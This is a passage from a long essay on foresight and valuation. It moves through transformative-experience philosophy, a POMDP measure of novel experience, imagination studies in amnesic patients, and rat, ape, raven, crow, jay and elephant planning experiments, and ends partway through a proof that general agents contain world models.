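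Amy Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, disputes step 2 instead. She describes "imaginative scaffolding", in which a person starts from past experiences and adds, removes or changes parts. A hiker who knows several desert trails can use it to work out what another would be like. Paul accepts this for familiar types of experience, but Kind doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between these and new types. For example, climbers often say that Everest changed their lives in ways they couldn't have understood beforehand, but a climber who has been up Kilimanjaro and used ice axes and oxygen masks has already had every obvious type of experience that Everest involves.

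Kind adds that imagining is a skill that few people practise. Before she had children, she made little effort to imagine parental love, and she suspects that most people give up after a few minutes or even seconds. Others have trained their imaginations. Temple Grandin, who designs equipment for handling cattle, pictured how her designs would work with different breeds and in different weather. The designs worked, although experienced handlers had doubted that they would.

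This example supports Kind less than it seems to. Grandin could build her equipment and correct her imagination when it was wrong, while people who imagine parental love can't check the result until they have a child. Kind reports that the few people in her audiences who had seriously tried to imagine it beforehand all said they had got it more or less right. But they judged this after becoming parents, when they may have misremembered what they had imagined.

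Kind admits that Mary may be an exception. Hume's man can imagine the missing blue because he has seen the shades on either side of it, whereas Mary has seen only black, white and grey, so she has no similar shades from which to imagine red. Kind takes a possible solution from the philosopher Paul Churchland. Untrained listeners hear a chord as a single sound, but trained musicians can imagine an unfamiliar chord from a list of its notes. If the experience of colour also has parts that people haven't yet noticed, Mary might be able to imagine red by combining them, though Kind presents this only as a possibility.

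Cath (2022, *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*) argues that knowledge of what something is like comes in grades. A veteran has gold knowledge of what war is like. An ambulance officer who reads a soldier's memoir and recognises similarities with her own work has silver, and someone who has only read about war has bronze. Step 2 is true if it is about gold knowledge, because only people who have been to war have that. But step 3 then becomes the claim that judging an experience's value requires gold knowledge, and Cath sees no good reason to accept this.

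His main argument is that memory is imperfect too. Someone deciding whether to return to a favourite holiday island imagines it but leaves out a great deal. Paul accepts that they can judge the trip's value this way. An imperfect picture can therefore be good enough, and one built from similar experiences might be too. This answers anyone who rejects such pictures merely because they are imperfect, but it doesn't show that they are as accurate as memories. Cath mentions work by Mathony and Messerli, who cite a meta-analysis as evidence that people are poor at predicting how happy an experience will make them, whether or not it is transformative.

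### A test for learning that starts from scratch

Paul has also worked with psychologists on a way to measure how new an experience is. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, 2024) contrasts seeing red for the first time with tasting an avocado and raspberry milkshake. A person who knows the ingredients can infer roughly what the milkshake will taste like, but a colour-blind person can't infer red from anything they have seen.

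The researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that must act without knowing everything about its surroundings. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and updates these probabilities after each observation. Its policy specifies what to do for each set of probabilities. The researchers treat the policy as the agent's knowledge and represent a new kind of experience as new observations the agent can make.

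The researchers then measure how long the agent takes to learn a good policy after the change, starting from its old policy. They compare this with the time taken by an agent that starts from a scrambled version of the same policy, which contains as much information but none of it useful. If both take about equally long, the old knowledge didn't help, and the researchers count the experience as transformative.

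Their test was inspired by *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's novel about a two-dimensional world. An agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid that contained one of four rectangles, and it had to work out which one. From any position it could tell only whether the object blocked each of five lines of sight, so it had to look from several sides. The reward was −0.1 for each movement, 2,000 for a correct guess and −1,000 for a wrong one. The researchers first checked that learning time reflected useful knowledge. Agents that kept 25% of a good policy took 30 seconds of computing time to relearn the rest, and those that kept 75% took 18 seconds.

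They then either enlarged the grid to 12 by 12 or added a third dimension, which let the agent jump up and look down on the object. The table shows average learning times over 1,000 runs.

| Change | Starting from the old policy | Starting from a scrambled policy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger grid | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |
| Third dimension | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |

Knowledge of the small grid cut the agent's learning time on the larger one by nearly 90%, but it made no reliable difference in three dimensions.

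This is a clear way to measure whether old knowledge still helps, but it may not isolate new kinds of experience. A screen that displayed the object's name would also make the old policy useless, though reading a label is hardly transformative. The third dimension also made the task so easy that prior knowledge could save at most about seven seconds. Ongchoco and colleagues describe the pattern only as a frequent sign of transformative experience, not as a definition of it. The simulation also leaves out uncertainty about value, because a correct guess earns 2,000 points before and after the change, whereas a person considering parenthood doesn't know how much they would value it.

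### Imagining new foods and new scenes

In 2013, Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens studied how people value foods they have probably never tasted, each combining two familiar ones, such as avocado and raspberry. They scanned people's brains and used the tendency of a group of nerve cells to respond less strongly when it has just been active. If imagining the mixture activates the memory of raspberry, the response to raspberry immediately afterwards should be weaker.

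This effect appeared in the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps assign value. People seemed to activate both memories at once, and the two ingredients briefly became linked in the brain. This supports Hume's account of combinations, since people imagine a new food by combining tastes they already know. But the scans concern how people arrive at a value, not whether it is correct. Orange juice and toothpaste are each pleasant, but someone who judged the combination by averaging the two would be disappointed.

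If people imagine new experiences by building them from memories, those with severe amnesia should have trouble doing so. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when a researcher asked HM, a famous amnesic patient, what he would do the next day, he replied, "whatever is beneficial." In 2007, Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus, and ten people without it, to imagine scenes such as lying on a tropical beach. Most of the patients described disconnected fragments. Some could imagine only the sky, according to *From memory to prospection*, while the comparison group described detailed scenes. The researchers suggested that the hippocampus assembles the parts of a scene into a coherent space, and that people need this both to remember and to imagine. A rival theory is that imagining the future depends on recombining details from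 past events.

Later studies gave mixed results. One of the original patients, P01, had imagined the scenes normally despite dense amnesia and the loss of half the volume of his hippocampi. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, tested Jon, who had a similar loss from early in life, and found that he could too. Both men still had some activity in their remaining hippocampal tissue, which may explain their success. Larry Squire and colleagues also reported in 2010 that their patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events normally. An earlier study had found that another patient, HC, couldn't describe future events, but *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports that she can.

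Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, found that patients with hippocampal damage were about as good as other people at working out how an event might have gone differently. They could add, remove and rearrange parts of a story, but they tended to avoid alternatives that required picturing a space. So a person may be able to predict what would happen without being able to imagine being there. The beach task doesn't show whether such a person could tell if they would enjoy being there, because a patient who can't picture a beach may still know that they like warm weather.

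### Asking someone who has been there

Dougherty and colleagues recommend asking other people, and Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested how well this works. In a 2009 experiment, 25 female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Each woman either saw the man's photograph and profile or learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The predictions based on the other woman's rating had errors about half as large. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, had a similar result. The participants still believed that information about the event itself would be more useful.

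One stranger's report is helpful only if people tend to agree. If 90% of people enjoy something, two people chosen at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If only half enjoy it, two people will agree half the time, and the report predicts no better than a coin toss. The women in the speed-dating experiment were students at the same university, so their tastes were probably more alike than those of strangers in general.

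These experiments weaken the idea that people should prefer their own imagination when they can get someone else's report. They don't test Paul's claim directly, because the students already knew what it was like to meet someone new. People have less past experience to draw on when they imagine a new kind of experience, but another person's rating should be just as informative if the two people are similar.

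### Salt and hunger in rats

Experimenters can change what an outcome is worth to a rat, as Robinson and Berridge (2013) did with salt in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a device then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

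The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that make the body act as if it badly needs salt. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had always found such salty water disgusting. They showed no new interest in the lever that signalled nothing. They did not taste the salt water again until later that day, and they then licked their lips and paws as rats do when they enjoy a taste. Once their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

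A learner that relied only on stored values would have kept avoiding the lever until it had tasted the salt several times in its new state. The rats stopped avoiding it before tasting the salt in that state, so they must have combined what the lever signalled with their current need.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a reinforcement learner with a built-in measure of how far its body is from its ideal state. An outcome is good if it reduces that distance. In a simplified example, suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a drink of salt water raises the level by 4. The drink is bad for an animal already at 10, because it increases the distance from 0 to 4, but good for an animal at 4, because it reduces the distance from 6 to 2. A learner that predicts salt can therefore work out whether salt would be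 good for it before it has ever drunk any in its current state.

The rats had probably never needed salt before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that laboratory animals almost never lack sodium, because their food contains plenty. But wild animals often lack sodium, so the rats' ancestors had experienced this outcome, and natural selection has had many chances to give rats a built-in liking for salt when they need it.

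*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* reviews experiments in which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that hunger and thirst can work quite differently. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. A rat that knew what each device had delivered, and that a thirsty animal should prefer a drink, would have favoured the lever, but these rats pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain.

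Another group had first received pellets and sugar water while thirsty, with no lever or chain in the cage. They later learned to use both devices while hungry, like the other rats. When tested thirsty, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had never pressed it while thirsty, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever delivers sugar water and that sugar water is good when one is thirsty. The first group could have learned the same thing about the lever but had never drunk sugar water while thirsty.

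One exception fits this explanation. When researchers used more dilute sugar water, thirsty rats favoured the lever without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty, so they treated it as a new case of something familiar.

Balleine found both patterns in the same animals. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it often when full, unless they had already eaten that food while full. But they didn't often open the flap in front of the food. They seem to have judged the food by their present state only when they were close to it.

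*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* proposes that distance in time explains much of the contrast. The salt lever came out for eight seconds, and the salt water arrived as soon as the lever retracted. A rat that pressed for food still had to walk to the flap and open it. On this account, built-in reactions to bodily needs respond mainly to what is about to happen, while learned values can guide actions whose results are further away. Dickinson had a similar experience. He ate watermelon in Sicily, later drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon and felt ill only when he saw it. The essay also mentions other possible explanations, including that the rats in the salt experiment had sometimes been slightly short of salt and had tasted traces of it in their food.

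### Prediction without valuation

These findings are good evidence that predicting an outcome and valuing it are separate abilities. The rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty changed how they used the lever, even though it was absent when they drank. The rats without that experience seem to have predicted the same outcome but given it an out-of-date value. LeCun's design for machines also separates the two abilities, into a world model and a cost module.

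The salt experiment shows that an animal can value an outcome correctly in a state it has never been in before, but it isn't a clear case of foresight. The salt water in that experiment had always come whatever the rats did, so gnawing the lever was not a way to get it. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, some rats had pressed a lever for salt water and received plain water without pressing, while others had pressed for plain water and received salt water without pressing. When the researchers made the rats short of salt, both groups pressed equally often. Their need for salt made them more active, but it didn't direct them to the action that had produced salt.

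A learner with a perfect world model or causal model can still fail at foresight if it can't judge how good or bad an outcome would be. It may have inherited a way to judge outcomes that mattered to its ancestors. To judge the rest, it needs to have experienced the outcome or something like it, or to learn its value from others. An inherited judgment can also be wrong about something the ancestors never encountered. For example, antifreeze tastes sweet, so a dog that correctly predicts the taste will want to drink it, although a small amount can kill the dog.

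## Whether animals that plan are using foresight or trained habits

An ape that carries off a tool and brings it back an hour later, when it can use it, may be planning ahead, or it may just like having a tool that has led to food before. The same doubt applies to ravens that save tools and, in a different form, to jays that store food. Older experiments with rats come closer to separating foresight from trained habit.

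### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported an experiment in which hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. Until then, the third group made many errors, like the rats that never found food. The day after they first found food, they made about as few errors as the rats that had found it all along. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned about the maze before their behaviour showed it.

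Stored values poorly explain why the rats that ran the maze for ten days without food improved so quickly once they found food there. Under the learning rule of Enquist and colleagues, value spreads back by one choice point per run, so it would take 14 runs with food to reach the first turn. A rule that credited every turn in a successful run would work faster, but it should also have helped the rats that found food on the first day, and they took many days to improve as much. The rats that started without food must have learned something useful during those ten days.

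Critics replied that leaving the maze is itself a small reward, and rats that never found food did improve a little. Latent learning also doesn't prove that rats plan. Once it found food, a rat with a successor representation, which stores how often each action leads to each later place, would change its route as quickly as a rat that plans.

### When a familiar food becomes unpleasant

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a more direct test in 1981. Rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind without pressing. The researchers then removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds. When they put the lever back, pressing it delivered no food. Rats that had learned to dislike the lever's pellets pressed it less than rats that had learned to dislike the free pellets.

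This method, outcome devaluation, works like the example of the wasps' nest in room A. The rats became ill while the lever was absent, so the stored value of pressing it should have been the same in both groups. They couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something bad, because pressing led to nothing. If illness had merely made the rats sluggish, it would have affected both groups. The rats must therefore have linked the lever to a particular food and taken account of that food's new value.

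Training can remove this flexibility. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed a lever less for a devalued food if they had made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500. Psychologists call an action goal-directed when it depends on the current value of its outcome, and a habit when it no longer does. An animal capable of foresight may therefore act from habit, especially after a lot of training.

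### Apes that save tools

Many planning experiments are based on the "spoon test", which comes from an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the chocolate pudding because she didn't bring a spoon, so the next night she takes one to bed. The psychologist Endel Tulving believed that only humans can mentally revisit the past and imagine the future. Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014) report in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* that he was willing to give up this view if an animal passed an equivalent of the test.

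Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tried such a test with bonobos and orangutans in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). The apes first had at least 11 trials to practise getting food by pushing a tube into an apparatus. In the test, a panel blocked the apparatus, and each ape had five minutes to choose from two suitable and six unsuitable tools. The experimenters then sent the ape to a waiting room and removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later, the ape could return and use the apparatus if it brought back a suitable tool.

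Six apes had 16 trials each and succeeded in 42 of the 96, or 44%. Scarf and colleagues calculated that apes acting at random would succeed 13% of the time. Such an ape would pick a suitable tool 25% of the time, and it also had to take the tool out and bring it back, which they treated as a coin toss. The orangutan Dokana succeeded 15 times and the bonobo Joey twice. Three of the six apes succeeded on their first trial.

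Dokana and a bonobo called Kuno then had to wait overnight, for 14 hours. Dokana returned with the right tool in 7 of 11 trials, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*, and Kuno did so in 8 of 12, according to Scientific American. Dokana sometimes brought an unsuitable tool and reshaped it to fit. She did this after she had returned, so it is little evidence of what she expected when she chose the tool.

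In a third test, the apes needed a hook and succeeded even though they could not see the apparatus while choosing. In a fourth test, apes received food for bringing back the hook without having to use it, but they rarely brought it. Mulcahy and Call argued that if the apes saved tools only because they were rewarded for it, they should have done as well in this test as in the others. Lind objects that the apes in the third test also received food for using the hook, which would have made it more valuable to them, while the link between the hook and the food was less obvious in the fourth test.

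The psychologist Daniel Povinelli's more basic objection was that the apes had learned to use the tube but had no experience with the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare", he told Science News (*Mental Leap*). He also noted that most apes did not bring the tube back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were learning that having it led to food.

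Mathias and Helena Osvath answered part of this objection in 2008. They taught two chimpanzees and an orangutan to suck fruit soup through a hose, then offered them the hose and three other objects in a room where they couldn't see the soup. After a delay of about an hour, the apes succeeded in 79% to 86% of their 14 trials. They did about as well when one of the other objects was a grape, which they could have eaten immediately. But the hose was again the only tool they had used to get soup.

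### Ravens that save tools and tokens

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five ravens on two tasks, with four ravens in each. In one task, the ravens learned in five trials to open a box of food with a stone, and had the chance to find out that other objects didn't open it. In the other, they learned in 35 trials to give a person a token in exchange for food. The researchers later offered the stone or token with three of the useless objects, and the ravens had to wait before they could use their choice. In two of the tests, the choice also included a small piece of food.

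| Test | Chance level | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 25% | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour wait | 25% | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute wait, with small food reward on offer | 20% | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| No wait, with small food reward on offer | 20% | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

One raven did not take part in the later tests with the stone because it had discovered how to open the box without the stone. When there was no stone or token to choose, every raven took the small food reward every time.

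Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize the first trials. The ravens had eight between them, four with the stone and four with the token, and chose the useful object every time. If they had chosen at random among four objects, the probability of this result would have been about 1 in 65,000. But Povinelli objects that the animal already valued the useful object more than the others, and the ravens had learned this preference in training. The first trials therefore rule out random choice and learning from the delayed test itself, but not a preference the birds already had.

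### A simulation that does not look ahead

Lind simulated both studies with the rule described earlier, in which a tool gains value because food has followed its use. He ran 500 simulated animals through the studies' training and tests, using the same settings for apes and ravens.

Lind's simulation can reproduce the ravens' apparent self-control. He set the value of the main food at 6 and of the small food reward at 2. With enough training, the value of taking the stone also approaches 6. Under his choice rule, an animal prefers an option worth 6 to one worth 2 by about 55 to 1, so it leaves the small reward without having to resist temptation. Without the part of the model that makes tools valuable, the simulated animals learned to take the small reward instead.

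| Pattern in the real animals | In the simulation |
|---|---|
| They preferred the useful object to the useless ones | Matched |
| Ravens did better than apes | Matched |
| Apes improved over the first two tests and did worse in the third | Matched |
| Ravens took the useful object less often when they had to wait and a small reward was on offer | Matched in direction, but the drop with tokens was too small |
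| Ravens chose the stone very often | Too low |
| Apes rarely brought the hook when they didn't need to use it | Too high |

Lind attributes the difference between species to their training. The ravens had more practice than the apes and had also learned that the other objects were useless. He suggests that the real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones because people had raised them and they already knew many objects and experimental tasks, while the simulated ravens started with no experience.

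The match is limited as evidence, partly because nobody knows how much the animals valued each object beforehand, so Lind could compare general patterns but not exact scores. The simulated ravens almost never took the small reward instead of the token, while the real ones did so in 15 of 56 trials when they had to wait. A planner that values food less the longer it has to wait might behave as the real ravens did.

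This is close to Kabadayi and Osvath's own argument. They point out that the ravens chose the stone or token more often when there was no wait, so its value can't have been fixed. Lind replies that the value also changes under his rule. In the test without a wait, the birds could collect food after every correct choice, and they had the most experience by then because this test came last. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas for which it has no predisposition. Lind's simulated animals also meet that definition, although they predict nothing, so the definition can't distinguish his explanation from foresight.

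Other defenders of foresight say that the theory of learning by association makes the wrong predictions. One argument is that an ape should value a tool less each time it picks it up and gets no food, so its performance should fall, but some apes improved. This counts against simple versions of the theory, but Lind's simulated apes also improved, because they received food later in each successful trial. Scarf and colleagues add that association should produce similar results in all apes and should also let monkeys succeed. In one study, six macaques failed all 17 trials after only a five-minute delay. However, animals can differ in how much they explore and what they tend to do with objects, and Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, mention that macaques could manage the task after extensive training.

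Osvath and Persson make a better argument from a study in which chimpanzees learned to exchange an object for food. When the chimpanzees had to wait an hour for the exchange, they did not save the object, despite the food it had brought them. A trained preference for an object evidently isn't always enough to make an animal save it. But when Osvath and Persson tried a similar exchange with other chimpanzees and orangutans, those apes succeeded, so the earlier failure may have had more to do with how the first chimpanzees understood the exchange.

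### Crows choosing among tools that had all worked

In the ape and raven studies, only the useful object had brought the animals a reward before. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, gave crows a choice of several tools that had all brought them food. The difference matters because children under five who remembered a problem they had seen still chose at random when given two attractive objects, only one of which would solve it.

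The crows learned to use a stick in a tube, a stone on a platform and a hook in a dispenser. They also learned the order of events in a trial. A crow saw a device containing food, chose an object in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. During this stage the device was always the tube. In the crucial test, the researchers showed the crow the platform or the dispenser instead, then offered the stick, stone, hook, a ball and a piece of apple.

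Four of the nine crows completed the training. In ten test trials each, they chose the right tool nine, seven, seven and three times, when guessing would average two. A crow that preferred the tool with the best recent record would have taken the stick and failed to switch between stone and hook. The three crows that scored seven or more did better than chance even if they had already learned to ignore the ball and the apple, which would raise chance to one in three.

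This is stronger evidence than the ape and raven studies provide, although it does not completely rule out association. A crow that had used stones on the platform might have thought of a stone when it saw the platform and still been inclined towards stones five minutes later, without expecting the platform to be available again. Boeckle and colleagues suggest a good test, in which the crow sees someone remove or destroy the device before it chooses. If the crow had been choosing the tool because it expected to use it, it should now take the apple.

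### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues avoided trained tools by studying how western scrub jays hide food, which they do naturally. Over six days, each jay spent some mornings in a room where it got breakfast and others in a room where it did not. The food at this stage was powdered, so the birds couldn't store it. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays whole pine nuts, with trays in both rooms for hiding them. The jays stored about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast as in the other.

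A jay might tend to store food wherever it has been hungry, so the researchers also ran a test in which one room offered peanuts for breakfast and the other offered dog food. When the jays could store both, they put more peanuts in the dog-food room and more dog food in the peanut room. Hunger can't explain this, since both rooms provided breakfast.

The jays had never recovered stored food from these rooms, so they were not repeating a choice that had been rewarded there. In this respect the study is better than those with apes and ravens. But a bird that relies on stored food may have an inherited tendency to spread different foods among different places, and that alone could explain the second result. Lind accepts that food storing lies outside his model. It remains unclear whether the jays anticipated breakfast or followed an evolved rule that produces the same behavior.

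### Mental time travel and future needs

The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis accept that animals prepare for the future but argue that only humans are capable of mental time travel, which is reliving particular past events and imagining particular future ones. They think both abilities depend on the same system, which can break remembered events into parts and combine those parts into new events.

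Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler proposed that animals can't anticipate a need they don't currently have. Under this Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, a hungry animal may prepare to eat, but a full one won't prepare for tomorrow's hunger. The rats that wanted salt as soon as they needed it don't contradict the hypothesis, because their need was already present. The experiments in which apes kept tools to get grapes later don't test it, since an ape that will like grapes in an hour probably likes them now.

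Jays offer a better test because they soon tire of a food they have just eaten. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which jays stored the food they would want later, even when they wanted something else at the time. The hypothesis is therefore probably too strong as a claim about all animals, although the doubts about specialised food storing apply here too.

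Anticipating a need may also be a separate ability from remembering events. In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which people who were best at remembering small details of past events had more trouble setting aside their present state when they planned. Davies and Clayton (2024) point out in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* that researchers have no accepted way to show that an animal consciously relives an event, because the evidence in humans comes from what people say. Experiments can determine whether an animal uses a predicted outcome to choose, but they may never determine what, if anything, the animal experiences when it makes the prediction.

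Musgrave and colleagues also filmed wild chimpanzees gathering termites. Adults brought 84% of their fishing probes, which they usually make from certain plants that may not grow beside the nest. They brought only 19% of the heavier sticks they use to reach underground nests, and mostly picked up sticks that earlier visitors had left there. An animal would arrive at this efficient division either by picturing the nest or by making the trip often enough. Critics point to an experiment in which apes needed at least eight tools for a later task and made fewer than two on average. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* adds that apes in the tool-saving studies did not hide their tools from others or put them somewhere safe, and often lost them.

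### Preparing for two outcomes at once

Planning sometimes requires preparing for several possible futures. In 2016, Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf dropped rewards into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so each could come out of either of two openings. Covering both openings catches every reward instead of half of them. Four-year-olds covered both from the start, but two-year-olds and apes usually covered one. None of the eight apes covered both on the first trial, and only three ever did. One of those three, a chimpanzee, did so in 34 of 84 trials.

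As in the other studies, the first trial matters most, because covering both openings brings more food, so an animal can learn to do it by trial and error. Failure is harder to interpret. Three-year-olds often covered only one opening, but in another study they did about as well as four-year-olds after someone showed them both methods, so they may have understood the problem without thinking of using both hands. Hope and colleagues mention unpublished work in which 4 of 21 chimpanzees covered both openings on their first trial, so the difference between apes and children may be smaller than it first seemed.

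Hope and colleagues tried the tube with 12 Asian elephants, which can bend their trunks to cover both openings. Each elephant had at least about 180 trials alone and as many with a partner. Eight covered both openings at least once, but only Nammei, a 16-year-old female, did so regularly. She started after 205 trials. From then on, she covered both openings in 46% of her trials alone and caught the food in 61.5% of them, compared with the 50% expected from covering one opening.

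Nammei took so long to start covering both openings that trial and error is a more likely explanation than foresight. She already tended to curl her trunk, so she only had to move its tip to the other opening. The other elephants may not have cared enough to try. An elephant can need 250 kilograms of food a day, so a few more pieces of apple hardly justify an awkward posture. The posture also often failed, since Nammei caught less than half the food that fell into the bend of her trunk. The other elephants' failure is therefore weak evidence that elephants can't consider two outcomes.

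### A bonobo and imaginary juice

To imagine an outcome, an animal must be able to think about something that isn't there. Before 2026, evidence that apes can pretend came mainly from play. Science News describes a young chimpanzee, Panpanzee, who pretended to pick insects off her body and feed them to a doll. In 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye reported controlled tests with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with people through symbols.

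An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi, a bonobo, where the juice was. He chose the cup that should still have contained juice 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. He did about as well with imaginary grapes. When one cup contained real juice and the other imaginary juice, he chose the real juice 78% of the time, so he probably didn't believe the imaginary juice was real.

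These results suggest that Kanzi could keep track of an imaginary object without mistaking it for a real one. He might instead have learned from real drinks to avoid a cup that someone has just tipped, although this would explain his results with grapes less easily. Either way, the experimenter supplied the imaginary situation, and Kanzi didn't have to predict the results of his own actions or choose an action based on such a prediction. He was also a single animal with an exceptional education.

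### Rats' brain activity for a path they had only seen

Brain recordings might show whether an animal represents an untried route before taking it. Researchers detect replay in the rat hippocampus by recording place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot.

Freyja Ólafsdóttir and colleagues (2015) let rats run along the stem of a T-shaped track while a transparent barrier kept them out of its two arms. The rats could see food in one arm. They then rested before they were allowed into the arms. The researchers noted the order in which place cells fired as the rats walked along each arm for the first time, then searched the recordings from the earlier rest for the same order. They found it for the arm where the rats had seen food, but not reliably for the other arm.

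If this is right, a rat's brain can put together a path that the rat has seen but never walked, and it does so more for a path that leads to food. It is hard to show that the match between the sequences isn't a coincidence. Researchers usually shuffle the data many times and count a sequence as a match if it fits the path better than 95% of the shuffled versions. About 50 out of 1,000 meaningless sequences should pass this test by chance. A much larger number is convincing only if the sequences are independent of each other. If a resting brain repeats one pattern 200 times for reasons unrelated to the new arm, and the pattern happens to resemble the order of cells in that arm, all 200 repetitions may pass.

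Researchers disagree about whether "preplay" occurs. George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported in 2011 that place cells in resting animals fired in the same order as they later did on a track the animals had not yet seen. Such activity would suggest that the brain has ready-made sequences and later assigns them to places. The activity couldn't be a prediction about the track. Delia Silva, Ting Feng and David Foster found no such sequences in 2015 and argued that earlier statistical tests had been too lenient. Dragoi's group has since defended preplay with further recordings.

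Ólafsdóttir and colleagues' comparison between arms partly addresses the possibility that the sequences were ready-made. The rats had walked along neither arm, so ready-made sequences should match both equally well on average. However, the study used only a few rats, so the sequences could still have matched one arm better by chance. The rats were also resting rather than choosing where to go, so we can't tell from the recordings whether these sequences affected their choices.

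### An experiment that could decide the question

The rat experiments are better evidence for foresight than the more impressive studies with apes and ravens, because they separate an action from its past rewards. The maze rats had run without food, and the rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment had never received food they disliked for pressing the lever. Lind recommends giving no rewards during the test, as in the devaluation method, so that animals can't learn from it.

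A planning experiment could do the same. Apes or ravens would first play with four tools and four devices, each opened by one of the tools, without ever finding food in them. The experimenters would then let each animal see food in one device, take the animal to another room and offer it all four tools. Only its first choice would count. Different animals would see food in different devices, so a liking for a particular tool couldn't produce the right answers. With 20 animals, nine or more correct choices would happen by luck only about 4% of the time.

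Several additions would rule out other explanations. Some animals would watch the experimenters destroy the device before choosing a tool. If they still took the matching tool, seeing the device had probably just brought that tool to mind. For other animals, the experimenters would change which tool opens which device and demonstrate the change away from the room where the animals choose. A planner would adjust immediately, while an animal that relied on stored predictions might not. To test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, the animals would choose a tool just after eating their fill of the food in the device, and get access to the device only when they were hungry again.

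## Whether capable learners acquire a world model without being given one

A learner that has to reach enough different goals might acquire a world model by learning from reward, even if no designer built one in. Past outcomes would then be all the training it needed, as the first view holds, but that training would give it information about where its actions lead, which the second view says it must have. Researchers have recently proved theorems about when learners must acquire a world model, and have looked for signs of planning inside trained networks.

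### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, where each action has a fixed chance of leading from one state to another. The agent can always see its current state and can get from any state to any other. Its policy chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far.

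The simplest goals are to reach a certain state at the next step or at some later time. The agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and their number is the depth of the goal. It may also be allowed to choose between two such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot usually chooses well, its choices contain information about how likely each course is to succeed.

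An examiner can use such choices to measure a probability. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time, a figure the examiner doesn't know. The robot must push the door ten times, closing it whenever it opens. Before the first push, it turns left to choose "at most *r* openings" or right to choose "more than *r*", and it succeeds if its choice proves correct. When *r* is 6, "more than six" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. When *r* is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent switches from right to left when *r* reaches 7, and from this switch alone the examiner can work out that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time.

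The theorem allows for mistakes. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ, which means that its chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, it may choose an alternative with a 48% chance over one with 52%, but not one with 38% over one with 62%. It may therefore switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the examiner's estimate less exact. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is never larger than this:

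|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

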